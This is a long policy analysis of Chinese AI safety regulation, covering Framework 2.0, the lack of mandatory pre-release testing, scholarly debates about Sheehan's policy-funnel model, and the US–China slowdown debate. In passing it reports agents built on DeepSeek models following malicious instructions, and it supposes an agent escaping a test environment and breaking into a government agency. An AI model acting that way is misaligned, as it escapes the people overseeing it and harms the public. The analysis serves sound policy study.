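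One of the framework's three concerns about catastrophe is that extremists and terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, particularly when a model can retrieve outside documents. As one remedy, the framework proposes that developers exclude sensitive material on these weapons from training data. Sheehan and Singer think this may be the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgment that modern models gain knowledge in training that has both peaceful and military uses.

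The framework also deals with the misuse of open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. This is a harder problem for Beijing because a developer can restrict an online chatbot but cannot take back a model that people have already copied. China's leading companies release many of their best models as open source. The experts documented a risk that comes partly from one of the Chinese industry's main strengths, which is better evidence of independent judgment than a warning about American models would be.

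The third concern is loss of human control. Its inclusion matters because the earlier phrase "under human control" could refer to a user's right to switch something off. The framework added catastrophic risks to a list that already included political ones, but it kept what Sheehan and Singer describe as the party's "unwavering focus" on risks from information content.

Sheehan and Singer expected the framework to preview technical standards and possibly regulations. So far they have been right about the standards. In 2026, a draft standard for grading the risks of AI applications used categories similar to the framework's, according to China Briefing's *China's draft standard on AI application security classification*. A standards report on AI agents proposed eight new standards, six of them as priorities for the next year or two. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays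 out AI agent threats* found that the report dealt mainly with near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorized tool use, but also included limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene. Concordia AI also reported that TC260 released a third edition of the framework in September 2026.

The experts' role in the framework is clearer than their role in any speech by Xi, because the framework's acknowledgments name the contributors. It is still unknown who proposed the passages on weapons or loss of control. The contributors also included companies that would have to follow any later standard, so the document is a compromise among experts with different interests, only some of whom are scientists who fear catastrophe.

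### No apparent duty to test for catastrophe

No Chinese rule now in force appears to require developers to test a model for catastrophic risk before releasing it. The 2023 measures on generative AI do require a security assessment before release. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) lists what providers must show to pass it: socialist values, no discrimination, fair commercial dealing, respect for individuals' rights, and adequate transparency and reliability. A model could meet all of these requirements and still be able to help someone make a pathogen.

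| Text | Can regulators enforce it against a developer? | Main risks covered |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures, 2023 | Yes | Political content, discrimination, users' rights, reliability |
| Generative AI standard, 2025 | Indirectly, through the filing process | 31 risks in data and answers, none of them loss of control |
| AI companion rules, 2026 | Yes | Emotional interaction with chatbots, protection of minors |
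| AI article of the amended Cybersecurity Law, 2026 | No, it mainly sets tasks for the state | Unspecified, under "risk monitoring" and "safety supervision" |
| Company commitments, 2024 and 2025 | No | General safety and undefined "frontier fields" |
| Framework 2.0, 2025 | No | Weapons knowledge, misuse of open models, loss of control |

None of the texts that regulators can enforce contains anything specific about catastrophe, which only a voluntary text discusses in detail. The Cybersecurity Law has the highest legal rank of these texts. Its new article on AI, which took effect on January 1, 2026, commits the state to supporting research, improving ethical norms and strengthening risk assessment. The law professor Zou Xuegeng explains that the same revision raised the maximum fine to 10 million yuan for network operators that neglect their security duties with especially serious consequences.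 Regulators could use this provision to punish an AI company after a disaster, but it does not specify what the company must test beforehand.

Courts can add some pressure. On September 7, 2026, the Supreme People's Court published an opinion on AI disputes that generally makes a company liable only if it was at fault. Under the official commentary, developers and providers owe a higher duty of care as their systems become more autonomous, according to Yablonskaya (2026) in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*. A company that had never tested a highly autonomous agent might therefore find it harder to defend itself. But lawsuits begin after someone has been harmed, and no company could pay for the damage from a catastrophe.

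Hu, an official at the think tank that certifies AI systems, wrote that China "should strengthen" independent testing of highly autonomous models before release and repeat the tests after major updates, new tools or wider permissions. China's methods for evaluating dangerous autonomous abilities still needed work. Hu's article is good indirect evidence that the law did not yet require such testing in late October, because an official in that position would be unlikely to recommend it so cautiously if it were already required.

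Regulators may privately ask companies for more than the published rules require. The filing process gives them wide discretion, and they do not publish the changes they demand, so an official could already be asking a company about cyberattacks or biological risks. A private request is weaker than a published duty because a company can't plan for it and outsiders can't check whether every company receives it. The 2023 measures cover only services for the public, so they do little about a dangerous model that a company uses only internally, and they do not clearly cover one that it only posts for others to download.

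When officials develop new tests, they tend to start with familiar problems. In July 2026, Chinese authorities began building a safety benchmark for AI models in response to concerns such as data leaks and false answers, according to Richard Chen's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026).

The United States has no general federal duty of this kind either. According to Compliance Week, President Trump's June 2026 order on voluntary testing does not authorize mandatory licensing. The same article expects China to add a few items to its existing check, which would be easier than creating a new system. A LessWrong post about *Emergency Response Measures* argues that China should pass a binding law at least as strong as California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. Its reasons are that a global catastrophe would hurt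 Chinese people and their rulers too, and that such a law would make China's appeals for cooperation more believable. This is a sensible argument about China's interests, but governments often neglect easy precautions against disasters that have not yet happened.

### Conditions that helped earlier outsiders

The following comparison is between two cases in which outsiders probably changed a regulation and the case of catastrophic risk. It is this report's own inference, not Carnegie's.

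| Condition | Delivery riders, 2020–21 | Generative AI draft, 2023 | Catastrophic risk, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public outcry | Strong | Weak, mostly experts and companies | Weak, mostly about foreign incidents |
| Fit with party fears | Strong: inequality and powerful platforms | Strong: falling behind the United States | Mixed: losing control of AI, but also falling behind |
| Sponsoring agency | CAC, after the State Council acted | Probably the economic planning agency, among others | Several interested, none clearly in charge |
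| Cost to growth | Low | None; the changes helped growth | Low for testing, possibly high for long delays |
| Concrete remedy | Relax deadlines and adjust algorithms | Soften particular clauses | Tests before release, with incomplete methods |

Catastrophic risk's biggest disadvantage is that it has no clear government sponsor. The CAC runs the filing system, CAICT belongs to the industry ministry, and the economic planning agency may be the patron of CnAISDA. Any of them could promote a rule on dangerous capabilities, but each might prefer to leave the burden and the blame to another. The CAC can issue regulations, but it built its expertise on content, and the technical staff are at CAICT, which has no power to regulate.

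The lack of an outcry may be less of an obstacle than it seems, because Chinese officials sometimes respond to harm abroad. China's rules on AI companions drew on a lawsuit over a teenager's death in Florida. A serious accident involving an American model might also prompt officials to act. Repeated warnings without an accident probably won't, unless party leaders decide that the danger threatens their own security.

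The cost of a safety rule depends on what it requires. Running extra tests on a few advanced models would be cheap compared with training them, but a rule that kept Chinese models off the market for months would conflict with the government's wish to catch up. Singer and Sheehan argue that Beijing loosened its restrictions in 2023 to boost growth. The scientists' best chance is therefore a narrow test that officials can add to the filing process. Framework 2.0 and CAICT's experiments have begun to provide the material for one.

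Both earlier cases were successes, so the comparison can't show how many other ideas met the same conditions and failed. The five conditions also overlap, since an agency is more likely to sponsor an idea that addresses the party's fears and costs little. The conditions are more useful for identifying what the scientists still lack than for predicting when they will get it.

### Policy entrepreneurs or state representatives

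Singer and colleagues call the founders of CnAISDA policy entrepreneurs, crediting them with some influence over the agenda and with setting up an organization, but not with producing any binding rule.

Other American analysts put more weight on the experts' usefulness to Beijing. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) describes a diplomatic campaign to shape international rules for AI. One example is a panel that Senator Bernie Sanders hosted on Capitol Hill in April 2026. Two leading Chinese AI experts, both "actively involved in Beijing's governance efforts," appeared by video and promoted China's contributions to safety and cooperation. A week later, China's vice minister of science and technology made a similar case at the United Nations.

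Wong and Fedasiuk are mainly concerned with trade and influence. They argue that if developing countries adopt Chinese standards, Chinese companies will export their models more easily, and American companies will face higher costs and political dilemmas. They write that Beijing can gain a good reputation even if its engagement is more for show than for substance. They want the United States to take part in international talks on AI so that China does not set the terms alone. Their objection is to who benefits when the experts speak, and it applies even if the experts are sincere.

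This argument's strongest point is that an expert who advises the Chinese government is unlikely to criticize Beijing's record in detail before American politicians, and that the government has little reason to promote one who would. The expert's praise for China's safety work at such an event is therefore weak evidence that the work is good. It is also weak evidence of the expert's influence at home, because diplomats can find an expert useful whether or not the ministries listen.

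Although these experts are useful abroad, their domestic work is not just for show. Framework 2.0 was a Chinese guidance document, and Hu's call for stronger testing appeared in a Chinese newspaper. Wong and Fedasiuk are right that Chinese regulators have so far treated model safety chiefly as a matter of regime security. They note that CAICT's safety benchmark includes a category for politically sensitive content. Their description fits the enforceable rules well but the newer guidance less well, because the guidance discusses how terrorists might use a Chinese company's open model, which protecting the regime's image does not require.

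Remler (2026), a former State Department adviser now at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues more broadly in *Red Lines* that Chinese AI governance is an instrument of political control and "not about safety in the Western sense." The party does not tolerate independent centers of power. Its rules require AI systems to reflect socialist values, refuse to produce subversive content and remain open to official inspection. Remler notes that even Framework 2.0 lists "challenges to existing social order" among its safety risks, and argues that China leaves the term "AI safety" undefined abroad, which hides what it means at home.

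*Red Lines* is mainly about the danger that Chinese models pose to the United States. Remler sorts the risks into military and cyber capabilities, censorship and espionage, and economic dependence. They can arise because the party uses a system directly, or because Chinese models spread abroad with their weaknesses. Remler therefore recommends, for example, that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release.

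Remler is persuasive about the purpose of the early rules, but political control and safety overlap more than the sentence about "the Western sense" implies. Remler says the party wants AI systems that remain visible, interpretable and subject to state oversight. In 2021, Gao Wen's team also named uninterpretable models as a source of danger, and scientists who fear a loss of control want people to be able to inspect a system and stop it. A government can build tools for this to protect its power and later use them against other dangers. Its motives will still affect which tests come first, and so far tests for political speech have come well ahead of tests for weapons.

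According to Remler, agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than their American counterparts. DeepSeek had signed the safety commitments of December 2024. A single comparison can't show whether signing made any difference, but it is hard to reconcile with a claim that Chinese scientists have already secured strong protection against misuse.

Sheehan's proposal for talks with China partly answers both critics, because it does not depend on trusting Chinese experts. He would end the talks if Beijing offered safety work only in exchange for looser chip controls. American officials could hold the talks while publishing the assessments that Remler recommends, which would show what a Chinese model can do. They might also learn from the talks whether the model's developers understand the danger.

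The same person can be both a policy entrepreneur and a representative of the state. Zeng's warnings at the UN Security Council and in the World Internet Conference report serve Chinese diplomacy. They probably also give Zeng some standing with officials at home, which a scientist would lose by embarrassing the government abroad. But an expert who depends on official approval will find it hard to press for something the government has publicly rejected. The American debate about slowing AI development put Chinese experts in roughly that position in the autumn of 2026.

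### The slowdown debate

In June and July 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, executives at Anthropic and more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies said that safety might require deliberately slower progress. Some mainstream Chinese media covered their statements, but the Chinese government did not respond. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei published an essay with a plan for slowing down, known as "pacing the frontier." He also called for tighter controls on chip exports to China and a crackdown on Chinese companies that train on the answers of American models.

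Within days, China's Foreign Ministry called the essay "fearmongering," and Global Times called it a "Cold War script." In another Global Times article, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), Chinese experts said that American supporters and opponents of a slowdown both wanted to contain China. On their own, these official reactions suggest that Beijing had rejected the idea of slowing down.

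Sheehan and Zhuang draw a different conclusion from the official statements and the wider Chinese debate. They note that the official criticism was overwhelmingly about how Amodei described China, with little about pacing itself. Much of the coverage in Chinese technology and business media was factual. Skeptics there tended to question the American executives' motives or ask whether a slowdown was feasible. In private conversations, some influential members of China's AI policy community expressed growing concern about new risks and interest in pacing as one response.

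The official response supports Sheehan and Zhuang's reading, since the summer proposals drew no attack but the September essay, which came with demands for export controls, did. But that essay was also more prominent and appeared shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington, so the government may have had other reasons to respond. The private interest in pacing is harder to assess, because Sheehan and Zhuang do not name the people who expressed it. They also say that the wider Chinese policy community is "in no way embracing pacing."

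At the September summit, the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on superintelligence and set up a channel for communicating about incidents, according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026). Xi repeated that AI must stay under human control, but neither side agreed to slow down AI development. Before the meeting, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and said this was China's position too. After the two sides met again in November, Trump announced that they would do "joint guardrails," but the Chinese record of the meeting contained little detail.

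Chinese experts openly discussed whether to slow frontier AI research at a forum in Hong Kong on December 2. Gao Wen said that "development is paramount" and opposed restrictions that would hinder it. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, objected to letting a few company chiefs decide how fast AI should advance and preferred to leave it to evidence and the market. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) presents the discussion as a rejection of the American proposals.

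The panelists were closer to the safety-minded scientists on tests and limits than the headline suggests. Gao made an exception for systems that can exceed their original design or change their own objectives. He and his coauthors described a similar danger in 2021, and a rule based on his exception would address catastrophic risk. Gong compared AI safety to civil aviation, where companies continue to innovate under strict safety requirements. Regulators certify an airliner before it carries passengers, so the comparison supports testing before release, even though Gong opposes a planned slowdown.

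Xue Lan, who moderated the panel, raised a problem with Gao's approach, warning that companies might not know in advance when a model would exceed the limits they had set. Restrictions on dangerous systems would then come too late unless developers also tested for early signs or stopped before reaching the danger. Xue did not endorse the American proposals, but the same concern leads some people to want a slowdown.

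Chinese companies are pursuing the self-improving AI that worries these experts. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu, a leading Chinese AI developer, wants its next model to be "fully self-training," and Tencent's chief AI scientist called AI that improves itself "a very plain idea." No Chinese rule appears to require either company to show first that it can control such a system.

### The state security minister's article

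On September 13, 2026, Caixin reported that the magazine *China Cyberspace* had published an article on AI governance that day by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. Chen runs China's main civilian intelligence service, so the article shows which AI risks matter to an official with real power over the subject.

Chen named six risks from AI, according to a summary of the article. The first was to political security, because hostile forces could use AI to mass-produce rumors and stir up conflict. The others were cyberattacks, espionage and data leaks, foreign monopolies over technology, damage to social order, and changes in warfare. Loss of control over AI was not among the six headings. *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (Halter, 2026), a French commentary on the article, says the party's main worry is that AI could weaken its hold on politics.

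Chen's list includes some of the scientists' concerns. Under cyberattacks, Chen cited two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs that AI could find software flaws in bulk, link them into attacks and endanger critical infrastructure. This is a form of large-scale misuse, but a minister of state security would not need a safety researcher to identify the risk.

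The CAC gave a different list less than two weeks earlier. Jiemian's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) reports that on September 1, Wang Lihong, deputy head of the bureau that collected comments on the generative AI draft, named five main security risks from AI. Concordia AI reported the same month that the CAC had flagged loss of control and the combination of AI and biology. If the CAC drafts the next rules, its list may affect the text more than Chen's. Chen's ministry could still object in the non-public rounds of comment.

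Chen's proposals may help the scientists more than the list of risks does. Hengesbaugh's *Why runaway AI development does not serve China's interests* quotes a translation in which Chen calls for faster work on special laws covering the research, development, application and supervision of AI. Hengesbaugh, a lawyer, suggests that Chinese developers should already worry about the personal consequences if their AI agent escaped a test environment and broke into a government agency.

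That proposal's mention of research is important because the 2023 measures exempt research, and a system that improves itself or evades its operators could be dangerous before any customer uses it. A law that covered laboratory work would close the gap, whether officials wrote it to protect the party or to prevent a catastrophe. Chinese experts had written their own drafts of an AI law by October 2026, according to Concordia AI, but the legislature had not scheduled one.

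## How other China scholars have received and contested the account

Scholars and teachers often use Matt Sheehan's papers to explain what China's AI rules contain, but they seldom discuss the policy funnel, his model of how officials arrive at those rules. No China scholar appears to have published a direct rebuttal of it. The main alternatives are separate accounts of Chinese technology policy that either cite Sheehan on other points or never mention him, so readers have to work out where these accounts conflict with his.

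### Citations, courses and two expert readers

The law professor Angela Huyue Zhang (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, cites Sheehan's 2023 overview in her first footnote to support a statement about how early China introduced its rules, and calls him "a highly-regarded expert in Chinese AI policy." She also mentions his view that the United States could learn from China's targeted, step-by-step approach. Neither reference concerns the funnel. The media scholar Haiqing Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, cites the same overview as an example of work that calls Chinese regulation "iterative."

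*Red Open Source*, Juraj Tomek's 2025 master's thesis at National Chengchi University in Taiwan, comes closer to using the model. It lists several works by Sheehan, including a separate entry for the chapter that presents the funnel. Three works are far too few to measure Sheehan's influence, but Zhang and Yu show that a scholar can accept his description of the rules without taking a position on his explanation.

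The 2023 overview has also become teaching material. An online casebook, *AI and the Law*, includes Sheehan's paper so that students can contrast China with the European Union, which the casebook calls the other pole of AI regulation. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI, recorded an audio version as a reading for students it expected to know less about policymaking in China than in other countries. The Center for International Relations and Sustainable Development published Sheehan's adaptation of the paper, and the business magazine The Wire China interviewed him about the paper in *Matt Sheehan on How China Is Shaping Its AI World* (2023).

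Students who read only this paper get a partly outdated picture, because it predates the milder final rules on generative AI.

Sheehan thanks Zhang Peng, Jamie Horsley and Jeremy Daum for "feedback and corrections" on an early draft of the 2024 paper. Horsley and Daum specialize in Chinese law, so their help makes basic legal errors less likely. It doesn't mean they endorse the funnel, and Sheehan accepts responsibility for any remaining mistakes. The paper still contains at least one slip, because it dates the clause on delivery riders inconsistently.

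Horsley had already studied the CAC in DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022). She found that the agency generally followed the legal procedures for making rules and often published drafts for a thirty-day comment period, which fits Sheehan's description of the process. But she also found that it published no annual rulemaking agenda, budget or description of its internal structure, all of which Chinese regulators normally release.

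Daum's best-known contribution is translation. His website, China Law Translate, published its English version of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) on July 13, 2023, the day the CAC posted the Chinese text. Horsley's article came out a year before Sheehan introduced the funnel, and Daum's later criticism of the draft rules on AI companions was about how a clause would affect users, so neither is an assessment of the funnel.

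### What older theories already explained

Political scientists had described most parts of the funnel long before China regulated AI. Sheehan doesn't name them in his 2023 paper, though he says he builds on a decade of work by other analysts of Chinese technology policy.

In *Policy Making in China* (1988), a study of the energy sector, Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg argued that ministries and provinces divided power among themselves below the top leadership. Bodies of equal rank could not give each other orders, so a large project went ahead only after long bargaining. Political scientists came to call this "fragmented authoritarianism." This theory explains why the CAC collects other agencies' signatures, and why an agency may be able to demand a clause in return. Zhang cites the book in discussing AI, which falls under many agencies at once. The 2023 measures on generative AI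 require each of the seven signatories to manage the technology within its own field.

Andrew Mertha updated the theory in *Fragmented Authoritarianism 2.0* (2009). He argued that agencies still bargained, but that journalists, nongovernmental organizations and previously marginal officials had joined them as policy entrepreneurs. Mertha compared three disputes over dams and concluded that opponents succeeded when they framed the issue well. At Dujiangyan, critics presented a dam as a threat to an ancient irrigation system, and officials canceled the project. At Pubugou, villagers who faced resettlement protested in large numbers, but the dam went ahead. The delivery riders' case is similar. *Renwu* magazine won concessions by describing riders' hardships to a sympathetic public, while prosecutors charged Chen, who had organized the riders.

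Wang Shaoguang's *Changing Models of China's Policy Agenda Setting* (2008) deals with an earlier stage, when an issue first gets officials' attention. Wang distinguished six routes by who raises the issue and how much the public takes part.

| Who raises the issue | Little public involvement | Much public involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Closed door | Mobilization |
| Advisers | Inside access | Reach-out |
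| Citizens | Outside access | Popular pressure |

Inside access means that advisers persuade leaders in private, and reach-out means that they appeal to the public to put pressure on leaders. Wang thought the closed-door and mobilization routes were fading by 2008, inside access had become normal, and popular pressure was frequent.

The riders' clause is mostly a case of popular pressure, though sociologists helped. The campaign against the news app Toutiao looks more like mobilization, since the party's newspaper attacked such apps for months before regulators wrote general rules for them. Scientists who warn of catastrophic AI risk have relied on inside access and, since 2023, on some reaching out.

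Sheehan's "world of ideas" groups the advisers' route with the citizens', although popular pressure produces headlines and a private briefing may leave no public trace. Tracing a regulation's terms through newspapers is therefore a good way to detect popular pressure, but it could miss much of the advisers' route, which Wang considered normal.

Sebastian Heilmann's work on policy experiments helps explain why Chinese officials revise AI rules so often. In *Policy Experimentation in China's Economic Rise* (2008), Heilmann described leaders who set broad goals, let lower levels of government try out methods and then spread the ones that worked. Officials also issued provisional regulations for trial periods. The "interim" measures on generative AI fit this description, and Sheehan likewise observes that the CAC often issues a rule, learns from the results and then writes another.

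But many of the experiments Heilmann describes began in particular cities or zones, whereas the CAC's AI rules applied to the whole country from the start. The local pattern is clearer in fields that Sheehan's papers leave out. *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes pilot projects in autonomous driving and financial AI that led from local experiments to national standards.

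Heilmann and Elizabeth Perry later traced this flexible style to the Communists' years of guerrilla warfare. Tomek applies the idea to DeepSeek and Alibaba, two developers of open models, and combines it with what Tomek calls Xi's flexible concentration of power. If Tomek is right, lower officials can experiment even under a dominant leader.

Sheehan adds mostly evidence and method to this literature. He identifies the committees, newspaper articles and advisers behind particular AI clauses, which a general theory can't do. He also pays close attention to foreign ideas, such as New York City's directory of algorithms, and to private technology companies, which hardly existed when Lieberthal and Oksenberg wrote.

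As a theory, though, the funnel is vaguer than its predecessors. Lieberthal and Oksenberg explain why agencies have to bargain, and Mertha explains why some outsiders succeed and others fail. Sheehan lists who takes part, in roughly what order and within what limits, but gives no general rule for who wins.

### The centralization objection

Lieberthal, Oksenberg, Mertha, Wang and Heilmann all developed these theories before Xi became leader in 2012. A critic can object that Xi has since gathered so much power that both the theories and the funnel are out of date.

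The CAC's history supports this objection. Chinese leaders created the agency to end the overlap among bodies that controlled the internet, the kind of fragmentation that Lieberthal and Oksenberg had described. An early study by MERICS, a German research institute, found that the CAC had not yet extended its powers much beyond censorship and propaganda. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, says the new agency struggled to rein in better-resourced rivals such as the Ministry of Public Security.

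The legislature then widened the CAC's authority with laws on cybersecurity, data security and privacy in 2016 and 2021. In March 2018 the party promoted the small leadership group above the agency to a central commission. Xi chairs the commission, and the CAC and the commission's office are the same body.

Sheehan places the CAC in the funnel's bureaucratic layer, below Xi. Horsley's research makes that boundary less clear, because the CAC's staff work for a commission that Xi leads. It also shows that Xi's role would be hard to observe. According to DigiChina, nobody had publicly reported a meeting of the commission as of August 2022.

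The most striking example of political power at the CAC is its punishment of the ride-hailing company Didi. Didi was the subject of the agency's first cybersecurity review, which opened on July 2, 2021, two days after the company raised $4.4 billion by selling shares in New York. Existing rules did not appear to cover the share sale. On July 10, the CAC proposed a rule that would cover such sales in future. It eventually fined Didi $1.2 billion and withheld the full decision on national security grounds. Horsley suspected that politics had mattered more than data security.

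CLAWS, an Indian military think tank, describes a still more centralized system in *Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC)* (2026). It calls the CAC a "super-regulator" that puts party authority ahead of administrative autonomy. It expects that in a crisis the party's top leaders would coordinate the CAC's work with intelligence and military cyber operations. But such emergencies are a poor guide to how officials draft a rule on chatbots.

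Two of Carnegie's findings are evidence that centralization has not made the older theories obsolete. If it had, ministries and scholars should rarely be able to change a CAC draft, large revisions should follow a signal from Xi or the Politburo, and the other agencies' signatures should be a formality. But the market regulator probably won an antitrust clause in 2021, and officials rewrote much of the generative AI draft in 2023 after Chinese experts criticized it. The second example is weaker evidence because the Politburo also called for AI development between the draft and the final text. Sheehan has other reasons to think Xi stayed out of the details, but they apply mainly to the earliest rules.

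A better reply is that Xi has the power to overrule any official in China, but not the attention to decide details such as how long someone may talk to a companion chatbot before it suggests a break. Someone else has to propose two hours, and others may object. Centralization changes what these people dare to propose more than it removes the need for them.

Zhang quotes a saying among Chinese lawyers that helps reconcile the two views: "small cases are adjudicated by law, while major cases are decided by politics." Rulemaking on delivery algorithms is closer to a small case, and the Didi case is closer to a major one. Catastrophic AI risk may also be becoming a major case, now that Xi speaks about loss of control and discusses AI with the American president. If so, the funnel will be least reliable for the rules that safety-minded scientists care about most.

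### Zhang on growth and lenient enforcement

Zhang does not dispute Sheehan's history. She argues that scholars have concentrated on what Chinese AI rules forbid and overlooked how the rules encourage the industry. Chinese officials depend on their superiors for promotion, so they watch closely for changes in policy. A regulation can therefore influence agencies, courts and investors through the message it sends, even if its protections are weak.

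Her best example of such a message comes from finance. For two decades, Chinese internet companies used offshore holding companies to raise foreign money despite restrictions on foreign investment in their sector. A 2015 draft law proposed stricter controls on these arrangements, but the final 2019 law didn't mention them. Many investors took the omission as a sign that the government would tolerate the arrangements.

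Zhang interprets the generative AI measures similarly. The final text emphasized tolerance and caution, and added the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress to its legal bases. She expects this to discourage agencies and judges from being strict. The government also has interests in the industry, since it invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products. American chip controls and a weak economy gave it more reasons to be lenient.

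Political content is the exception. In early 2023, authorities told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer ChatGPT through their platforms, and Apple later had to remove about a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store. Zhang calls the result a "bifurcated" approach, which controls information tightly but is friendly to industry in most other respects. Hendrix (2024) explains in *How China Regulates Tech* that Zhang's book *High Wire* sets out a wider theory, the "dynamic pyramid model," which focuses on the main players in Chinese technology regulation and their incentives.

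The Carnegie Endowment's later account of policy cycles also connects lenient rules with a weak economy, so Carnegie and Zhang largely agree about 2023. They would disagree about how a new rule that protects the public but burdens companies will turn out. Zhang's argument implies that such a rule will usually be vague and that officials will seldom enforce it, unless the harm threatens social stability. In Sheehan's account, scholars and journalists can get a meaningful duty imposed on companies if their cause suits the party.

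The evidence so far is mixed. Neither the 2023 measures nor the riders' clause sets fines of its own, as Zhang would expect. But the rules on AI companions are hard to call lenient. According to the University of Cologne, Chinese regulators now treat emotional dependence as a distinct category of risk. The rules forbid virtual partners for minors, and ByteDance and Alibaba closed their AI agent features on the day the rules took effect.

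Some judges have also sided with people against companies that use AI. A contributor to ChinaFile's online forum *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* describes the case of a man in Hangzhou who supervised quality control for a language model. After an upgrade, his employer said AI could do much of his job and tried to move him to a lower-paid post. When he refused, the company fired him. A court ruled the firing illegal and awarded him compensation. An arbitration commission in Beijing reached a similar decision, on the grounds that adopting AI was the company's own choice.

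These cases are consistent with Zhang's expectation that Beijing would act decisively once a danger became obvious. She worries that top officials may recognize some AI dangers too late to reverse them. Officials can see lonely teenagers and dismissed workers, but they might not see that an AI system is beyond anyone's control until the damage is done. She is more pessimistic than Sheehan about what scientists' warnings can achieve in advance.

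Her theory also relies on the kind of bargaining that Sheehan describes. She argues that a law is a believable signal because competing agencies had to agree on it, and that higher-ranking laws are stronger signals. By that standard, the 2023 measures were a fairly weak signal, because they rank below a national law and have "interim" in their title. Because the legislature has not passed an AI law, companies lack the strongest assurance that Zhang's theory allows.

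### Yu on managed pluralism

Yu mentions Sheehan's work but chooses a different approach, one that does not rely only on policy documents, policymaking processes or the rivalry with the United States. Yu starts from an official slogan, "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show." In Yu's account, the stage consists of electricity, data centers, chips, skilled people and the platforms that connect them. The show is "managed pluralism," in which many companies compete on a stage that the state builds and governs.

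Much of the evidence concerns physical infrastructure. In 2022, Beijing launched a national strategy to move computing from the crowded eastern provinces to western ones, where land and power are cheaper. Officials plan large data centers together with wind, solar and nuclear plants. Government purchasing rules and tax breaks guarantee some demand for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers trying to replace imports. The state is not a single actor, since provinces and cities compete for talent and investment.

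*Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China’s AI Development Path* supports part of this picture. It rejects the idea of comprehensive top-down control and describes a government that influences AI companies as an investor and customer as well as a regulator.

Yu's argument implies that a company's influence on a regulation depends on its place in the state's plans. Officials should be more willing to accommodate Huawei, which China needs for chips, than a maker of romantic chatbots. The companion rules fit this prediction, because the final version exempted many work and research tools but became stricter about virtual relationships for children. But Sheehan could explain the same result with experts' complaints about the draft's scope, so this case does not distinguish the two accounts very well.

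The delivery riders are a better test. Chips and electricity don't explain why a regulation on news feeds protects riders' rest, whereas Sheehan can point to a magazine article and to advisers who remembered it. Companies also help shape the rules they work under, since several helped draft the standard that chatbots have to meet.

Yu is more useful on subsidies and local policy, which Sheehan chose not to cover and which may affect Chinese AI more than any CAC rule does. Sheehan's papers are a better starting point for learning why a clause exists, but Yu explains more about why a company can train a large model at all.

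### Yaqiu Wang on state control and rights

Yaqiu Wang's *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (2026) does not mention Sheehan or Carnegie. Wang argues that the party treats information control as a core requirement in AI design, and that Chinese models carry this control abroad. Wang also argues that China's proposals for global AI governance defend state sovereignty but give little attention to individual rights.

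The evidence about models comes partly from tests in which leading Chinese systems have refused questions, evaded them or repeated official positions on subjects such as Tiananmen, Xinjiang, Taiwan and Xi. Developers in Uganda built a local-language chatbot on an Alibaba model, and the China Media Project found that it repeated Beijing's preferred narratives about China and softened criticism of Uganda's government.

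Wang's evidence from diplomacy consists mainly of omissions. China's 2025 action plan for global AI governance mentions privacy but not freedom of expression or access to information. China did not sign the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights. Its officials also endorse cultural diversity in joint statements, although the Australian Strategic Policy Institute found that China uses minority-language models to deepen its surveillance of ethnic minorities.

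Carnegie itself published a similar view in a May 2026 paper, which describes China's approach to AI governance as a means of entrenching state control instead of safeguarding individual liberties. Wong, Fedasiuk and Remler make related criticisms but are more concerned with American interests.

If Wang is right, a Chinese AI regulation will never give people an effective defense against the state. The regulation may restrict what a company does with personal data, but it will leave the police and the censors free to use AI as they like. Drafters will leave out any right that conflicts with political control, or make it unenforceable.

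Sheehan concedes most of this. In the 2024 paper he writes that the rules give citizens "meaningful protection from Chinese companies" but not the same protection from the party-state. He adds that many foreigners see this as a contradiction that defeats the purpose of regulation, while in China it is "simply the reality." His best reply to Wang is therefore that protection from companies still matters. For example, delivery riders are safer with a few more minutes for each order, even if they can't challenge police surveillance.

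Wang and Sheehan also study different stages. Tests of a finished chatbot can show that it censors, but not who proposed the other clauses of the regulation governing it. Political control could be non-negotiable while scholars, companies and ministries bargain over the rest of a regulation. The 2023 revision of the generative AI draft followed that pattern.

This division limits what the funnel can explain. "The rest" is large in a regulation on delivery algorithms but would be small in one on police use of facial recognition. Anyone who generalizes from Sheehan's cases to all Chinese AI policy will overestimate how open it is.

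### The draft AI laws as a test

The national AI law could help show which of these accounts is more accurate, because Chinese legal scholars have already drafted what they want it to say. A contributor to ChinaFile compares three drafts, from the China University of Political Science and Law, the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and Nanjing University.

The drafts differ on who should be liable when AI causes harm. The one from the University of Political Science and Law would make the provider of an underlying model liable if it knew or should have known about misuse, with exemptions for open-source models. The academy's draft would hold developers liable for failures such as inadequate safety testing. The Nanjing draft would divide liability according to each party's fault, control and contribution to the harm.

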